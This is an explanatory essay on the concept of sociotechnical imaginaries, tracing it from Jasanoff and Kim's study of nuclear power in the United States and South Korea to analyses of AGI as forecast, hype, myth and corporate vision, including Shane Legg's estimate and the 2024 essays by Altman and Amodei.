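# AGI as a sociotechnical imaginary

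## What a sociotechnical imaginary is

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about, and that institutions already act on. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009, in a study of why the United States and South Korea had treated nuclear power so differently. Other scholars soon used it to study stem cells, smart cities and many other subjects. Since about 2024, several have applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can.

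In social theory, an imaginary is the stock of pictures and assumptions through which a group understands its common life. Unlike the everyday adjective, which means unreal, the noun does not imply anything about whether the things pictured exist. *Hearts and minds*, a paper on emotion in this literature, points out that a sociotechnical imaginary is both a tool that social scientists use and the thing they use it to study.

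The concept comes from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another. Its researchers ask how scientists come to agree on a claim, why engineers build a machine one way rather than another, and how regulators decide that a risk is acceptable. By the mid-2000s, they had spent decades studying laboratories and clinics. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling for a research project planned for 2007 to 2009, criticizes the field for paying less attention to the governments and publics that promote or refuse new technologies.

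The concept builds on Jasanoff's older idea of co-production, the thesis that people make knowledge and social order together, with each shaping the other and neither coming first. For example, an agency that must set a limit for radiation exposure needs scientists to supply a number. The number then helps to justify the agency's authority, and the agency funds further research. The concept of imaginaries extends this thesis to the future. Many arrangements of science and society are possible at any moment, and according to the Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, shared visions help to explain why some win support over others.

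One example in the 2007 proposal is Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist famous for claiming to have made stem cell lines tailored to individual patients. In 2005 he turned out to have fabricated results. Foreign commentators expected disgrace, but in one poll nearly 70 percent of South Koreans wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to produce early human embryos by cloning. Jasanoff and her colleagues thought that these respondents were judging the fraud by what the research promised for the nation's economic future, not misunderstanding it.

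### From nations to companies

Jasanoff and Kim built on earlier writers who had treated imagination as something groups do. Benedict Anderson had described nations as imagined communities, and Charles Taylor had written about the shared sense of legitimacy that lets ordinary people take a social order for granted. Neither gave technology much of a role. The anthropologist George Marcus and colleagues gave it a larger one in 1995 with the idea of "technoscientific imaginaries", but they looked only at how scientists pictured the future, according to *Capturing the invisible. Sociotechnical imaginaries of energy. The critical overview* (Rudek, 2021). Jasanoff and Kim chose the word "sociotechnical" because they wanted to include the rest of society.

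Jasanoff and Kim first published a definition in *Containing the Atom* (2009), which describes an imaginary as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that can be seen in how people plan and carry out "nation-specific" projects in science and technology. Many later papers keep this wording, including *Sociotechnical imaginaries of low-carbon waste-energy futures*, a study of British waste policy. Under this definition, imaginaries belong to nations. A company could serve a nation or sell it equipment, but could not have an imaginary of its own.

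Jasanoff rewrote the definition six years later, in the introduction to *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), a book she edited with Kim. The new definition covers "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Behind these visions is a shared idea of how people should live together, in a society that is "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology". In *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the concept, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) identify two main advances in the new version. It extends the concept from states to corporations, social movements and professional societies, and it provides a fuller scheme for comparing imaginaries across political systems, places and periods.

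Some authors conflate the two definitions. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on AGI and corporate authority, quotes the 2015 wording but credits it to the 2009 article. The error obscures a change the paper depends on, since only the 2015 definition lets a scholar speak of an imaginary held by AI companies.

### The 2015 definition, clause by clause

A sociotechnical imaginary must be "collectively held", which excludes private dreams. The Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* says that one person's vision becomes an imaginary when other people adopt it and start working to make it real. Until then it is at most what scholars call a vanguard vision, a future promoted by a small group that believes itself ahead of everyone else. The definition doesn't specify how many people must adopt the vision, or which people.

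A vision is "institutionally stabilized" once laws, budgets and routines sustain it, so that it no longer depends on its first promoters. South Korea is an unusually literal example because it wrote such a vision into its constitution. President Park Chung Hee issued an authoritarian constitution in 1972 to extend his time in office. Its chapter on the economy included a new article calling on the country to promote science and technology for national economic development, so anyone who wanted to dispute that purpose now had to dispute the constitution.

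"Publicly performed" covers speeches and ceremonies, but also more modest events. One chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* concerns Rwanda, where Paul Kagame's government planned to use information technology to rebuild after the genocide. At the opening of a rural computer center, schoolchildren sang and performed a comic sketch they had written about computers transforming their lives. Performances like this advertise a policy and also let people practice their roles in the future it describes.

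"Desirable" here means desirable to those who hold the vision, and an analyst who uses the word need not agree with them. One of the book's cases is Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who at 24 dreamed of bringing most of the world under British rule. That future was desirable to him and to the settlers and investors who joined him, but for the black workers of southern Africa it meant segregated compounds and a century of racial domination.

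The remaining clauses tie the technology to a way of living. A plan to build faster trains becomes part of an imaginary when it comes with a picture of who will travel, who will govern and what sort of country the trains will unite. The phrase "attainable through, and supportive of" means that technology is supposed to bring about the social order, which in turn is supposed to keep science going. The American engineer Vannevar Bush's 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* proposed such an exchange, in which the government would supply steady money and let scientists set their own agenda, and their research would secure the nation's power and welfare.

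### Feared futures

Jasanoff deliberately limited the definition to desirable futures, although much talk about technology is about fears. Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, a chapter of a master's thesis, summarizes her reasoning: efforts to build new technological futures usually rest on "positive visions of social progress", and fears attach to an existing hope.

Her account also includes fears. The 2009 article already described science policy as balancing hopes against two worries, "fears of either not realizing those futures or causing unintended harm". Officials have often invoked the first fear, of missing the desired future. The Harvard STS Program's *Resources*, an annotated list of policy texts, calls such threats "negative imaginaries" and gives examples from decades of Western speeches and reports. They include President Kennedy's announcement of the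 moon landing program, when Americans still had the Soviet satellite Sputnik in mind, and the US National Academy of Sciences' 2007 warning that the country was falling behind. These texts mostly use the threat to argue for pursuing the desired future faster.

It is less clear whether fear of unintended harm counts as an imaginary. A second, shorter statement of the definition in *Dreamscapes of Modernity* adds "(or of resistance against the undesirable)" after "desirable futures". In the book's closing chapter, Jasanoff treats dystopian fiction as evidence of "what harms societies are most desperate to avoid" (quoted in Walton 2022, *Science Fiction, Technology, Technoscience, Innovation*). The most natural reading is that a picture of catastrophe is not an imaginary by itself, but that people who organize against the catastrophe for the sake of a future they prefer may well hold one. The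 text leaves the question open, and different authors have emphasized different parts of the definition.

### Nuclear power in the United States and South Korea

Both countries linked nuclear energy to the nation from the start, and both drew on the same American offer. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower said that the force behind the bomb could also serve peaceful ends. *Containing the Atom* examines how officials in each country then interpreted and used that offer.

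American officials never quite stopped associating nuclear power with the bomb. In Jasanoff and Kim's account, they presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and so had to be contained. Containment began with the steel and concrete around the reactor but went well beyond it. Congress contained the financial damage by capping what the industry would owe after an accident, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978. Jasanoff and Kim also cite two of the Court's rulings from 1983. One let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license plants on the assumption that buried waste would stay buried. The other arose from the Three Mile Island accident and concerned public fear.

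In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident reinforced the view of Americans who already pictured nuclear power as a runaway technology, and regulators responded with stricter controls. When the operator wanted to restart the undamaged reactor next door, a residents' group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the psychological harm to people living nearby. The Supreme Court held that environmental law did not require this, which left the commission responsible for radiation but not for people's fear of it. After Chernobyl in 1986, American officials and companies stressed that the Soviet reactor had lacked a containment building like theirs. The long dispute over nuclear waste has also focused on containment. The Department of Energy's plans for a repository in New Mexico include permanent markers to warn off people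 who might dig there in the distant future.

South Korean leaders imagined what Jasanoff and Kim call "atoms for development". In January 1947, when the country had no reactor, the newspaper *Donga-ilbo* was running a series called "Scientific Design for Reconstructing the Fatherland". President Syngman Rhee spoke at an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul in 1956, and a physicist in the early program recalled that Rhee asked him the next year whether Korea could build a bomb. Under Park, the reactor became a sign that the country was catching up. The danger these leaders feared was staying poor and dependent, and the low limit on liability for nuclear accidents reflects that. In 1975 South Korean law set the limit at 3 billion won, about $6.2 million. Even after increases in 1987 and 2001, it remained far below the American total of around $10 billion.

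Three Mile Island was therefore understood differently in South Korea. National newspapers ran articles on the safety of Korean plants in the first week of April 1979, but the accident was regarded as a minor mechanical and electrical malfunction. The country's nuclear program kept growing, both then and after Chernobyl.

Opposition came with the democracy movement of the late 1980s, and much of it was also framed in terms of development. Tim Shorrock, an American journalist whom Jasanoff and Kim cite, had argued in 1982 that South Korea's orders were rescuing the American nuclear industry. In 1988 the safety of two planned reactors became a major issue in the National Assembly, and the science ministry invited experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to calm the public. After protests on Anmyŏn Island, where the government had planned to put nuclear waste, another ministry set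 up a foundation in 1992 to win people over. The government finally found a site in 2005 by offering the host region $300 million, an annual fee and the headquarters of the national nuclear company, and several localities competed for it. Nevada, by contrast, fought for decades to keep a nuclear waste repository out of Yucca Mountain. When an international consortium agreed to build South Korean-designed reactors in North Korea, even many South Korean activists who opposed nuclear power or sympathized with its opponents welcomed the plan.

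Two countries make a small sample, and these two differed in more than their visions. South Korea had little fuel of its own, and in 1979 it had a military-backed government that could silence critics. The growth of protest after 1987 suggests that repression had kept some opposition down. Jasanoff and Kim point to historians who find considerable willing support for Park's regime among ordinary people, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Even once people could speak freely, officials still promoted reactors and waste sites as development, and many opponents still judged them by what they did for the nation. This is better evidence for their thesis, because a shortage of fuel explains why a country builds reactors but not why people argue about them in those terms.

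A technology can be the object of an imaginary and still work. The reactors in this comparison powered homes in both countries, and the core at Three Mile Island did melt. Each population shared a vision of what reactors were for and what might go wrong with them, and that vision shaped laws, budgets and protests. A shared vision can also lead to laws and funding for a technology that never works. In both cases, STS scholars apply the symmetry principle, explaining true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes.

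### How an imaginary grows

The final chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* sorts the book's cases into phases. According to Matthew Paskins's review for the British Society for Literature and Science, imaginaries originate among elite groups, become embedded through association with "tangible things and cultural goods", often provoke resistance, and spread as the picture of the future stabilizes.

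Rhodes's career is a stark example of this sequence. *Dreaming Ideas into the World*, Anne Ploin's essay for TORCH, a humanities research center at Oxford, traces how an idea he had as a young man physically reshaped southern Africa. New engineering made his mines profitable, railways brought in labor from across the region, and compounds kept black workers under watch and apart from white ones. Discriminatory laws then fixed the arrangement in place. By the time opponents could organize, they faced mines, railways and compounds as well as an argument. Embedding extended the idea's reach beyond the people it persuaded, because those who never believed in Rhodes's empire still had to live and work inside it.

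The phases don't always follow one another in order. Eisenhower's offer took the American vision of the atom abroad when its embedding at home had barely begun, years before organized resistance. Jasanoff writes that an imaginary carried to a new place requires "situated re-embedding" before it takes root, so extension, on this account, involves a good deal of rewriting by the people who receive it. South Korean leaders, for example, kept the reactor but replaced most of the story about it.

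Paskins objects that the book barely covers how visions pass from one person to another. For instance, it mentions the Rwandan schoolchildren's sketch but not what the sketch contained. This gap matters for any vision that spreads mainly through stories, interviews and films, as AGI does.

### Where the term AGI came from

The founders of AI research in the 1950s already hoped to build machines with the full range of human abilities, and they called this goal artificial intelligence. By the 1990s most researchers worked on narrower problems, such as recognizing speech or playing chess, and the original goal no longer had a name of its own. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology and international security that warned of an arms race. Few people noticed the term, which he used for systems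 that would rival or surpass the human brain and could replace people in almost any industrial or military task.

The term came into use separately. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book of essays on machines that could think broadly, and Shane Legg, a former colleague, suggested the same three words. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007, and annual conferences under that name began the following year. The group was small and well outside the mainstream of the field. In 2010 Legg co-founded the London company DeepMind to pursue the goal of building such machines, and Google bought it in 2014.

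OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory co-chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Its founding announcement committed it to advancing "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, and used the phrase "human-level AI" where later documents would say AGI. Its April 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", now one of several competing definitions. Other companies adopted the goal after the success of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek announced AGI as its purpose in 2023, and in January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta, the owner of Facebook, would build general intelligence too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and wrote later that year about "powerful AI" instead, though the system he described would be smarter than a Nobel Prize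 winner in most fields.

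## How an imaginary differs from a forecast, an expectation, hype and a myth

On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had suggested the name AGI, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent. His provisional figure was 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. People have called statements like this forecasts, expectations, hype, myths and even conspiracy theories. They use these words interchangeably in everyday speech, but a researcher needs different evidence to justify each one.

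### Forecasts and expectations

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, with a date or a probability, and it can turn out right or wrong. It is still a forecast if few people believe it or nobody wants the event, as when meteorologists forecast a hurricane. A sociotechnical imaginary, by contrast, needs people who share it, institutions that act on it and a future that its holders desire. It doesn't need a date. South Korean leaders, for example, could imagine "atoms for development" without naming the year in which the country would count as developed.

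In STS, expectations are beliefs about what a technology will do that circulate and change how people behave in the present. The study of these beliefs is called the sociology of expectations. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that many ventures in science and technology get their momentum from expectations, especially before there is a product to sell, when nobody has shown that the technology is useful and investors must keep funding it. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) presented the approach in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, a journal editorial that STS authors still cite. Scholars who take this approach are interested in performativity, the power of a statement to help bring about what it describes.

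Many expectations are never stated as forecasts. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* distinguishes foresight, which experts carry out with explicit methods, from the constant informal anticipation in science and technology. A doctoral student who picks a topic because everyone in the department seems sure it will matter is acting on an expectation, even though nobody has given a date or a probability.

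To show that a belief works as an expectation, a researcher has to find people acting on it. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an article for MIT Technology Review, reports that a senior executive at an AI company said AGI always needs to be six months to a year away. The executive explained that if it were further off, the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm, and if it were almost here, there would be little point in joining. A date that helps with hiring could still prove correct, so evidence that an expectation influences people doesn't show whether it is accurate.

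The subtitle of Brown and Michael's paper, "Retrospecting Prospects and Prospecting Retrospects", refers to how people remember past visions of the future and use those memories to argue about new ones. Both critics and defenders of AGI do this. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large technology companies, wrote about the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars of public money on ambitious AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and missed its goals. Ben Goertzel, defending AGI in the MIT Technology Review article, recalled the pundits who had explained why human flight would never happen. Both chose precedents that suited their arguments, and we can't learn much about AGI from either.

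### How a promise becomes a requirement

Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described in the 1990s how people become bound by expectations that they were at first free to ignore. *Sociotechnical Fictions* (Belsunces, 2025) summarizes his account and later work on it. The process begins when someone claims that a technology could do something valuable. At this stage, the claim is only an option, and most such claims lead to nothing.

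If researchers, companies and officials accept the claim, they put it on an agenda, such as a research program or a company strategy. This gives funders a reason to pay, and their money creates a protected space in which developers can work on something that could not yet survive in a market. But those who took the money have to show progress, and others begin to make plans that depend on the result. Engineers translate the promised scenario into technical specifications and judge their work against them, so what was an option becomes a requirement.

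Belsunces's main example, the metaverse, fits this sequence well. The idea came from *Snow Crash*, a 1992 science fiction novel about an immersive virtual world. In late 2021, Mark Zuckerberg changed Facebook's name to Meta and promised to build such a world. Investors, governments and artists took up the idea, and engineers made products for it. As of 2025, the metaverse had not delivered what Zuckerberg promised. The sequence obliges people to try to deliver, but it can't make the technology work or make customers want it.

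The obligation can also fall on people who never made the promise. A company that doubts a rival's claim may still match the rival's spending because falling behind looks worse than wasting the investment. The AI Now Institute finds this reasoning in talk about AGI, where people assume that if one company doesn't build it, another will.

All of this can happen with a new battery or a faster chip, without anyone having a view about how people should live. An expectation becomes part of an imaginary only when people connect the technology with a social order they want. Van Lente's sequence is still useful for studying imaginaries because it explains one way a vision can become stabilized. By the time the original promoters leave, other people have budgets and jobs that depend on the vision.

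### Vanguards and investors

Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist of science at Cornell University, introduced the idea of vanguard visions in a 2015 chapter on synthetic biology, whose pioneers hoped to engineer organisms from standard parts. A vanguard vision may include a full picture of a better society, as an imaginary does, but only a small group holds and promotes it. If a researcher finds that its supporters are mostly the people who thought of it, it is still a vanguard vision.

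AGI was one in the early 2000s. Legg told MIT Technology Review that talking about it then put you on the "lunatic fringe", and that people at conferences were still rolling their eyes a lot at DeepMind's founders in 2010. Goertzel gives three reasons for the change. The annual AGI conference, often coordinated with mainstream academic meetings, attracted more students each year. DeepMind gave the term the respectability of a company. And the early believers knew powerful people in the technology industry, including the investor Peter Thiel, with whom Goertzel once spent a day at a San Francisco hotel "trying to drum AGI into his head". Goertzel is recalling events he took part in, and he admits he has little idea what really happened. But his account describes how a vision passed from one person to another, which Paskins found missing from *Dreamscapes of Modernity*.

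Thiel and other investors had to decide whether to put money into the vision. In textbook economics, an investor lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and a payoff, and works out whether the investment is worthwhile. But nobody can list every possible outcome of a new technology. The German sociologist Jens Beckert argues in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that investors then rely on "fictional expectations", stories about the future that they act on as if they were true.

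An expectation can be fictional in Beckert's sense without being false. Investors can go along with a business plan much as readers go along with a novel's plot without mistaking it for a news report. Belsunces adds that a shared story coordinates investors, whose combined decisions may then help to produce the future they imagined. You could test whether a sales projection is a fictional expectation by asking how much of it the data would support without the story. The data would probably support most of an established supermarket chain's projection, but may support none of the projection for a company whose product doesn't exist yet.

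### Hype, deep hype and sociotechnical fiction

Hype is exaggerated talk about the future, intended to persuade people that a technological change is desirable and inevitable. The best-known account is the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which a technology passes through inflated expectations and then disillusionment before it comes into ordinary use. Many scholars consider this too simple but accept that attention and confidence rise and then fall.

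To judge whether a statement was hype, a researcher has to compare it with what the speaker had grounds to say at the time, because a well-grounded statement can also turn out to be wrong. Theranos, a blood-testing company that Belsunces discusses, is an easy case because it advertised tests that its machines could not reliably perform. A claim about a machine that nobody has built is harder to judge, since there is no performance to compare it with.

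*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), a theoretical paper, proposes "deep hype" as a separate category for such cases. Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilization in a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now. Ordinary hype depends on an opportunity that investors must seize before it closes, and disappointment usually follows. With deep hype, the opportunity stays open for years. Besides AGI, the paper lists nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces as examples.

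Uncertainty helps sustain hype about AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine uncertainties. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Because AGI has no agreed definition, for instance, investors with different hopes can support the same company. Uncertainty about timing lets promoters describe AGI as near enough to justify urgent spending but too far away for anyone to hold them to a deadline. Frightening claims can keep attention on AGI as well as hopeful ones can, which is unusual for hype.

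The concept of an imaginary explains something that hype doesn't, which is how interest in a technology might last through repeated disappointments. But it fits the grandest promises, such as an end to scarcity, much better than it fits predictions with dates, which anyone can check when the time comes. The paper quotes several dated predictions, including one by Dario Amodei that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and one by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves also suggests that changes in predicted dates often reflect funding cycles. That may well be true, but the paper doesn't show it, because it doesn't compare the dates of predictions with the dates of funding rounds.

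While hype describes how strongly people promote a future, Belsunces's other term, sociotechnical fiction, concerns the imagined thing itself. Such fictions take the form of metaphors, scenarios, prototypes and technical documents. People use them in science and technology to work on things that don't exist yet, usually without recognizing that they are using fiction. According to Belsunces, these fictions make unfamiliar things understandable, arouse curiosity, stir feelings such as excitement or fear, and guide decisions about what to build.

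Much of this is ordinary and even necessary. *Sociotechnical Fictions* compares it to the law's treatment of a corporation as a person, which lets the corporation own property and be sued although everyone knows it isn't one. The paper also draws on the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's observations of high-energy physicists, who had to represent a new particle and plan measurements of it before they had any way to detect it. In this sense, a sociotechnical fiction can later become a fact.

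The paper on deep hype uses the term more narrowly, calling AGI a sociotechnical fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". Feasibility was irrelevant under the earlier definition, which included the physicists' particles even though they turned out to exist. The earlier definition is more useful, because a researcher can apply it by examining how engineers and investors treat AGI today, without predicting whether AGI is feasible.

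Sociotechnical fictions are also narrower in scope than imaginaries. The metaverse is an imagined object, while an imaginary would include the society that people expect to live in once they have it. Belsunces says these fictions animate imaginaries, and one fiction can animate several. In the 1950s, for example, South Korean and American officials both pictured the peaceful atom but placed it in different national futures.

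### Myth, conspiracy theory and ideology

In everyday English, a myth is a popular belief that is false. Scholars of culture use the word for a story through which a community explains where it came from and where it is going. Vincent Mosco, who studied the early internet in *The Digital Sublime* (2004), thought it mattered more whether people still live by a myth than whether it is true. Writers who call AGI a myth often use the word in both senses at once.

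The AI Now Institute writes of a "mythology" around AGI and calls it "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use AGI to override almost any other concern. If a machine will solve everything, that justifies whatever it takes to build it. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said that data centers should expand because people are not organized to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it. According to the institute, promoters of earlier technological fixes at least had to explain how the fix would work, while promoters of AGI can leave that to the AGI.

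In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call the term AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They also argue that belief in AGI leads people to credit a program that is good at predicting words with the ability to fix social problems. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who suggested using AI against homelessness.

These texts combine an argument about how people use the idea of AGI with a judgment that the technology is shallow. The judgment has aged badly. The AI Now Institute relied on a survey from early 2025, in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and models have improved greatly since. The argument about how people use the idea doesn't depend on the survey. Even if AGI arrived next year, Schmidt's argument would be open to the same criticism,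 because it treats a political problem as one that can wait for AGI.

Heaven goes further and compares AGI to a conspiracy theory. Believers in both can adjust their theory when events go against it, think a better future depends on uncovering hidden truths, and hope for salvation from the horrors of this world. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many AGI enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, they made such an adjustment, moving their dates for AGI back instead of doubting that it would come. Jeremy Cohen, a McMaster University researcher on conspiracy thinking in technology circles whom the MIT Technology Review article quotes, had earlier studied a group in Arizona who believed they were immortal. When members died, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong.

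The comparison with the immortals seems unfair to at least some believers in AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2027, sees a disappointing model and changes the date to 2029 has responded to evidence as a good forecaster should. A believer who could not describe any result that would lower their confidence would be more suspicious. David Krueger, an AI researcher in the same article, says that the real article of faith is the belief that AGI won't come.

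A conspiracy theory in the usual sense also explains events by the secret plans of a powerful group, which believers in AGI don't do. Heaven concedes that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy theory, and suggests late in the article that the heads of AI companies might be the ones secretly in control. But these executives announce their aim in public and raise money for it. The article is more convincing about how hard the idea of AGI is to refute than about its resemblance to a conspiracy theory.

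Ideology is the most political of these labels. An ideology is a set of ideas about how society should be run. In the critical sense of the word, it also makes some group's power seem natural or necessary. Researchers show that a belief is ideological in this sense by asking whom it benefits and whose objections it helps to dismiss. Belsunces Gonçalves connects AGI with two ideologies. Cyberlibertarianism holds that technology and free markets bring freedom and that democratic governments get in the way. Longtermism gives great moral weight to people in the far future.

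The label fits some promoters of AGI, but the paper applies it too widely. It calls both Goertzel and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky cyberlibertarians. Goertzel opposes regulating AGI, but Yudkowsky wants governments to ban its development by international agreement, which fits poorly with free-market fundamentalism. The two share a belief about how much AGI would change the world. Political opponents normally have different ideologies, but they can share an imaginary. In South Korea, for example, officials and many antinuclear activists both judged reactors by what they did for the nation.

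### Legg's estimate under each label

All of these notions can be applied to Legg's 65 percent, but they lead a researcher to look for different things.

| Notion | Question about the estimate | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Will Minimal AGI exist before 2028? | Results on an agreed test |
| Expectation | Who is changing their plans because of it? | Hiring, enrollment and research programs |
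| Vanguard vision | Do people outside Legg's circle want this future? | Supporters who have no part in building AGI |
| Fictional expectation | Do investors rely on it where they can't calculate? | Valuations that collapse without the story |
| Hype | Is 65 percent more than Legg had grounds to say? | What Legg knew in November 2026 |
| Deep hype | Does the date move back as it gets closer? | Legg's earlier estimates |
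| Sociotechnical fiction | Do people already plan around Minimal AGI as a definite thing? | Prototypes, scenarios and technical documents |
| Myth | Does it belong to a story people live by? | How they retell it, and what they excuse with it |
| Ideology | Whose power does it help to justify? | Who gains, and whose objections it silences |
| Sociotechnical imaginary | What way of life do people expect AGI to bring, and which institutions act on that? | Laws, budgets and public performances |

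According to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, a page in an unofficial archive of statements by AI leaders, Legg first estimated in 2009 that there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. Belsunces Gonçalves cites the same estimate from 2011, and Legg repeated it to the broadcaster Hannah Fry in December 2025. His date has stayed the same for 16 years, whereas under deep hype it should have kept receding, although other people's dates may have moved.

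The meaning of the forecast has been less stable. Legg defined AGI in a post as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *No Virginia AGI is not imminent* that this moved the goalposts from a definition the two had discussed publicly the year before. If a definition becomes easier to meet, the probability of meeting it rises even without any progress in AI.

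Legg was more specific in the December 2025 interview. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg described minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later. To pass the proposed test for AGI, a system must complete all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to every detail of the system must fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

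Such a test makes it possible to score the forecast once a few details are settled. The search takes months, so a system finished in November 2027 might not pass until 2028, and the scorers would have to decide which date counts. Testing conditions can also affect the result. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive environments, when it used the standard software for connecting models to the test. With software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9 percent.

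Once the scorers agree on the outcome, they can grade the forecast with a common measure called the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Minimal AGI arrives in time, Legg's 65 percent scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225, and if it doesn't, (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225. The old estimate of 50 percent would score 0.25 either way. Raising the estimate from 50 to 65 percent therefore improves Legg's expected score only if the true chance is above 57.5 percent. One result can't show that 65 percent was the right number, so people who assess forecasters look at many predictions together, as Todd (2026) did for AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

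None of the other rows in the table can be scored this way. Researchers can still get the answers wrong, and they can check one another's evidence about hiring or budgets, but no outcome in 2028 will settle whether Legg's estimate was part of a myth. Nobody can score a statement about AGI without a definition, either. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society pointed out that neither specified a definition or a test.

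A forecast can also be part of an imaginary. Suppose that a science ministry quotes Legg's 65 percent in a plan to rebuild the country's schools and hospitals around AGI. The figure is still a forecast, and at the end of 2027 anyone can still check whether Minimal AGI has arrived. But officials are also using it to support a shared picture of how people should live. If Minimal AGI hasn't arrived, the ministry may keep the plan and change the date. Even if it has arrived, as Legg thought likely, rebuilding the schools around it could still be a mistake.

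## How the heads of AI companies describe the future

Forecasts like Legg's often reach the public in essays where the head of a company describes how people will live once the technology arrives. Two such essays appeared in 2024, neither of them a product or research announcement. On September 23, Sam Altman of OpenAI posted "The Intelligence Age", which is about 1,000 words long, on his personal website. In October, Dario Amodei of Anthropic posted "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten times as long, on his.

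In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett of Columbia University compares how Sam Altman and Dario Amodei describe the future. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which here means reading closely for what a text includes, what it leaves out and whose position its wording supports. Barkett argues that both men rely on the same four rhetorical operations and that the position of their companies pushes them to do so, but doesn't claim that their predictions are wrong.

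### The futures in the two essays

Altman predicts that everyone will eventually have a team of AI experts working for them, that children will have virtual tutors, and that people will fix the climate and settle space. He thinks superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away, which means roughly 2030 to 2035 if "a few" is two to four. The danger he describes most concretely is that a shortage of computing power would make AI a tool for the rich and lead to wars over it, which he proposes to prevent with more chips and energy.

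In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a "powerful AI" that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, ending most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to 150. He also wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that support its strategy. He compares this plan to Atoms for Peace, the American offer that South Korean leaders adapted to their own purposes in the 1950s.

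Neither Altman's essay nor Amodei's relies on the term "AGI". Altman's English text, which Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文* reprints below a Chinese translation, uses "superintelligence" once and never uses "AGI". Amodei uses "AGI" three times, once to describe how other people talk and twice to explain why he avoids it. Barkett still treats both essays as visions of AGI, which is reasonable because the systems they describe would meet most definitions of it. But the shared vision evidently doesn't depend on the term, and a researcher who searched company writing for "AGI" would miss Altman's essay.

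### Four rhetorical operations

Barkett calls the first operation self-exemption, in which a writer distances himself from people who make grand prophecies before making one. Amodei begins by explaining why he has said little about AI's benefits. He writes that companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists, and that he dislikes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Barkett thinks the disclaimer makes the prophecy more believable, but doesn't accuse Amodei of bad faith.

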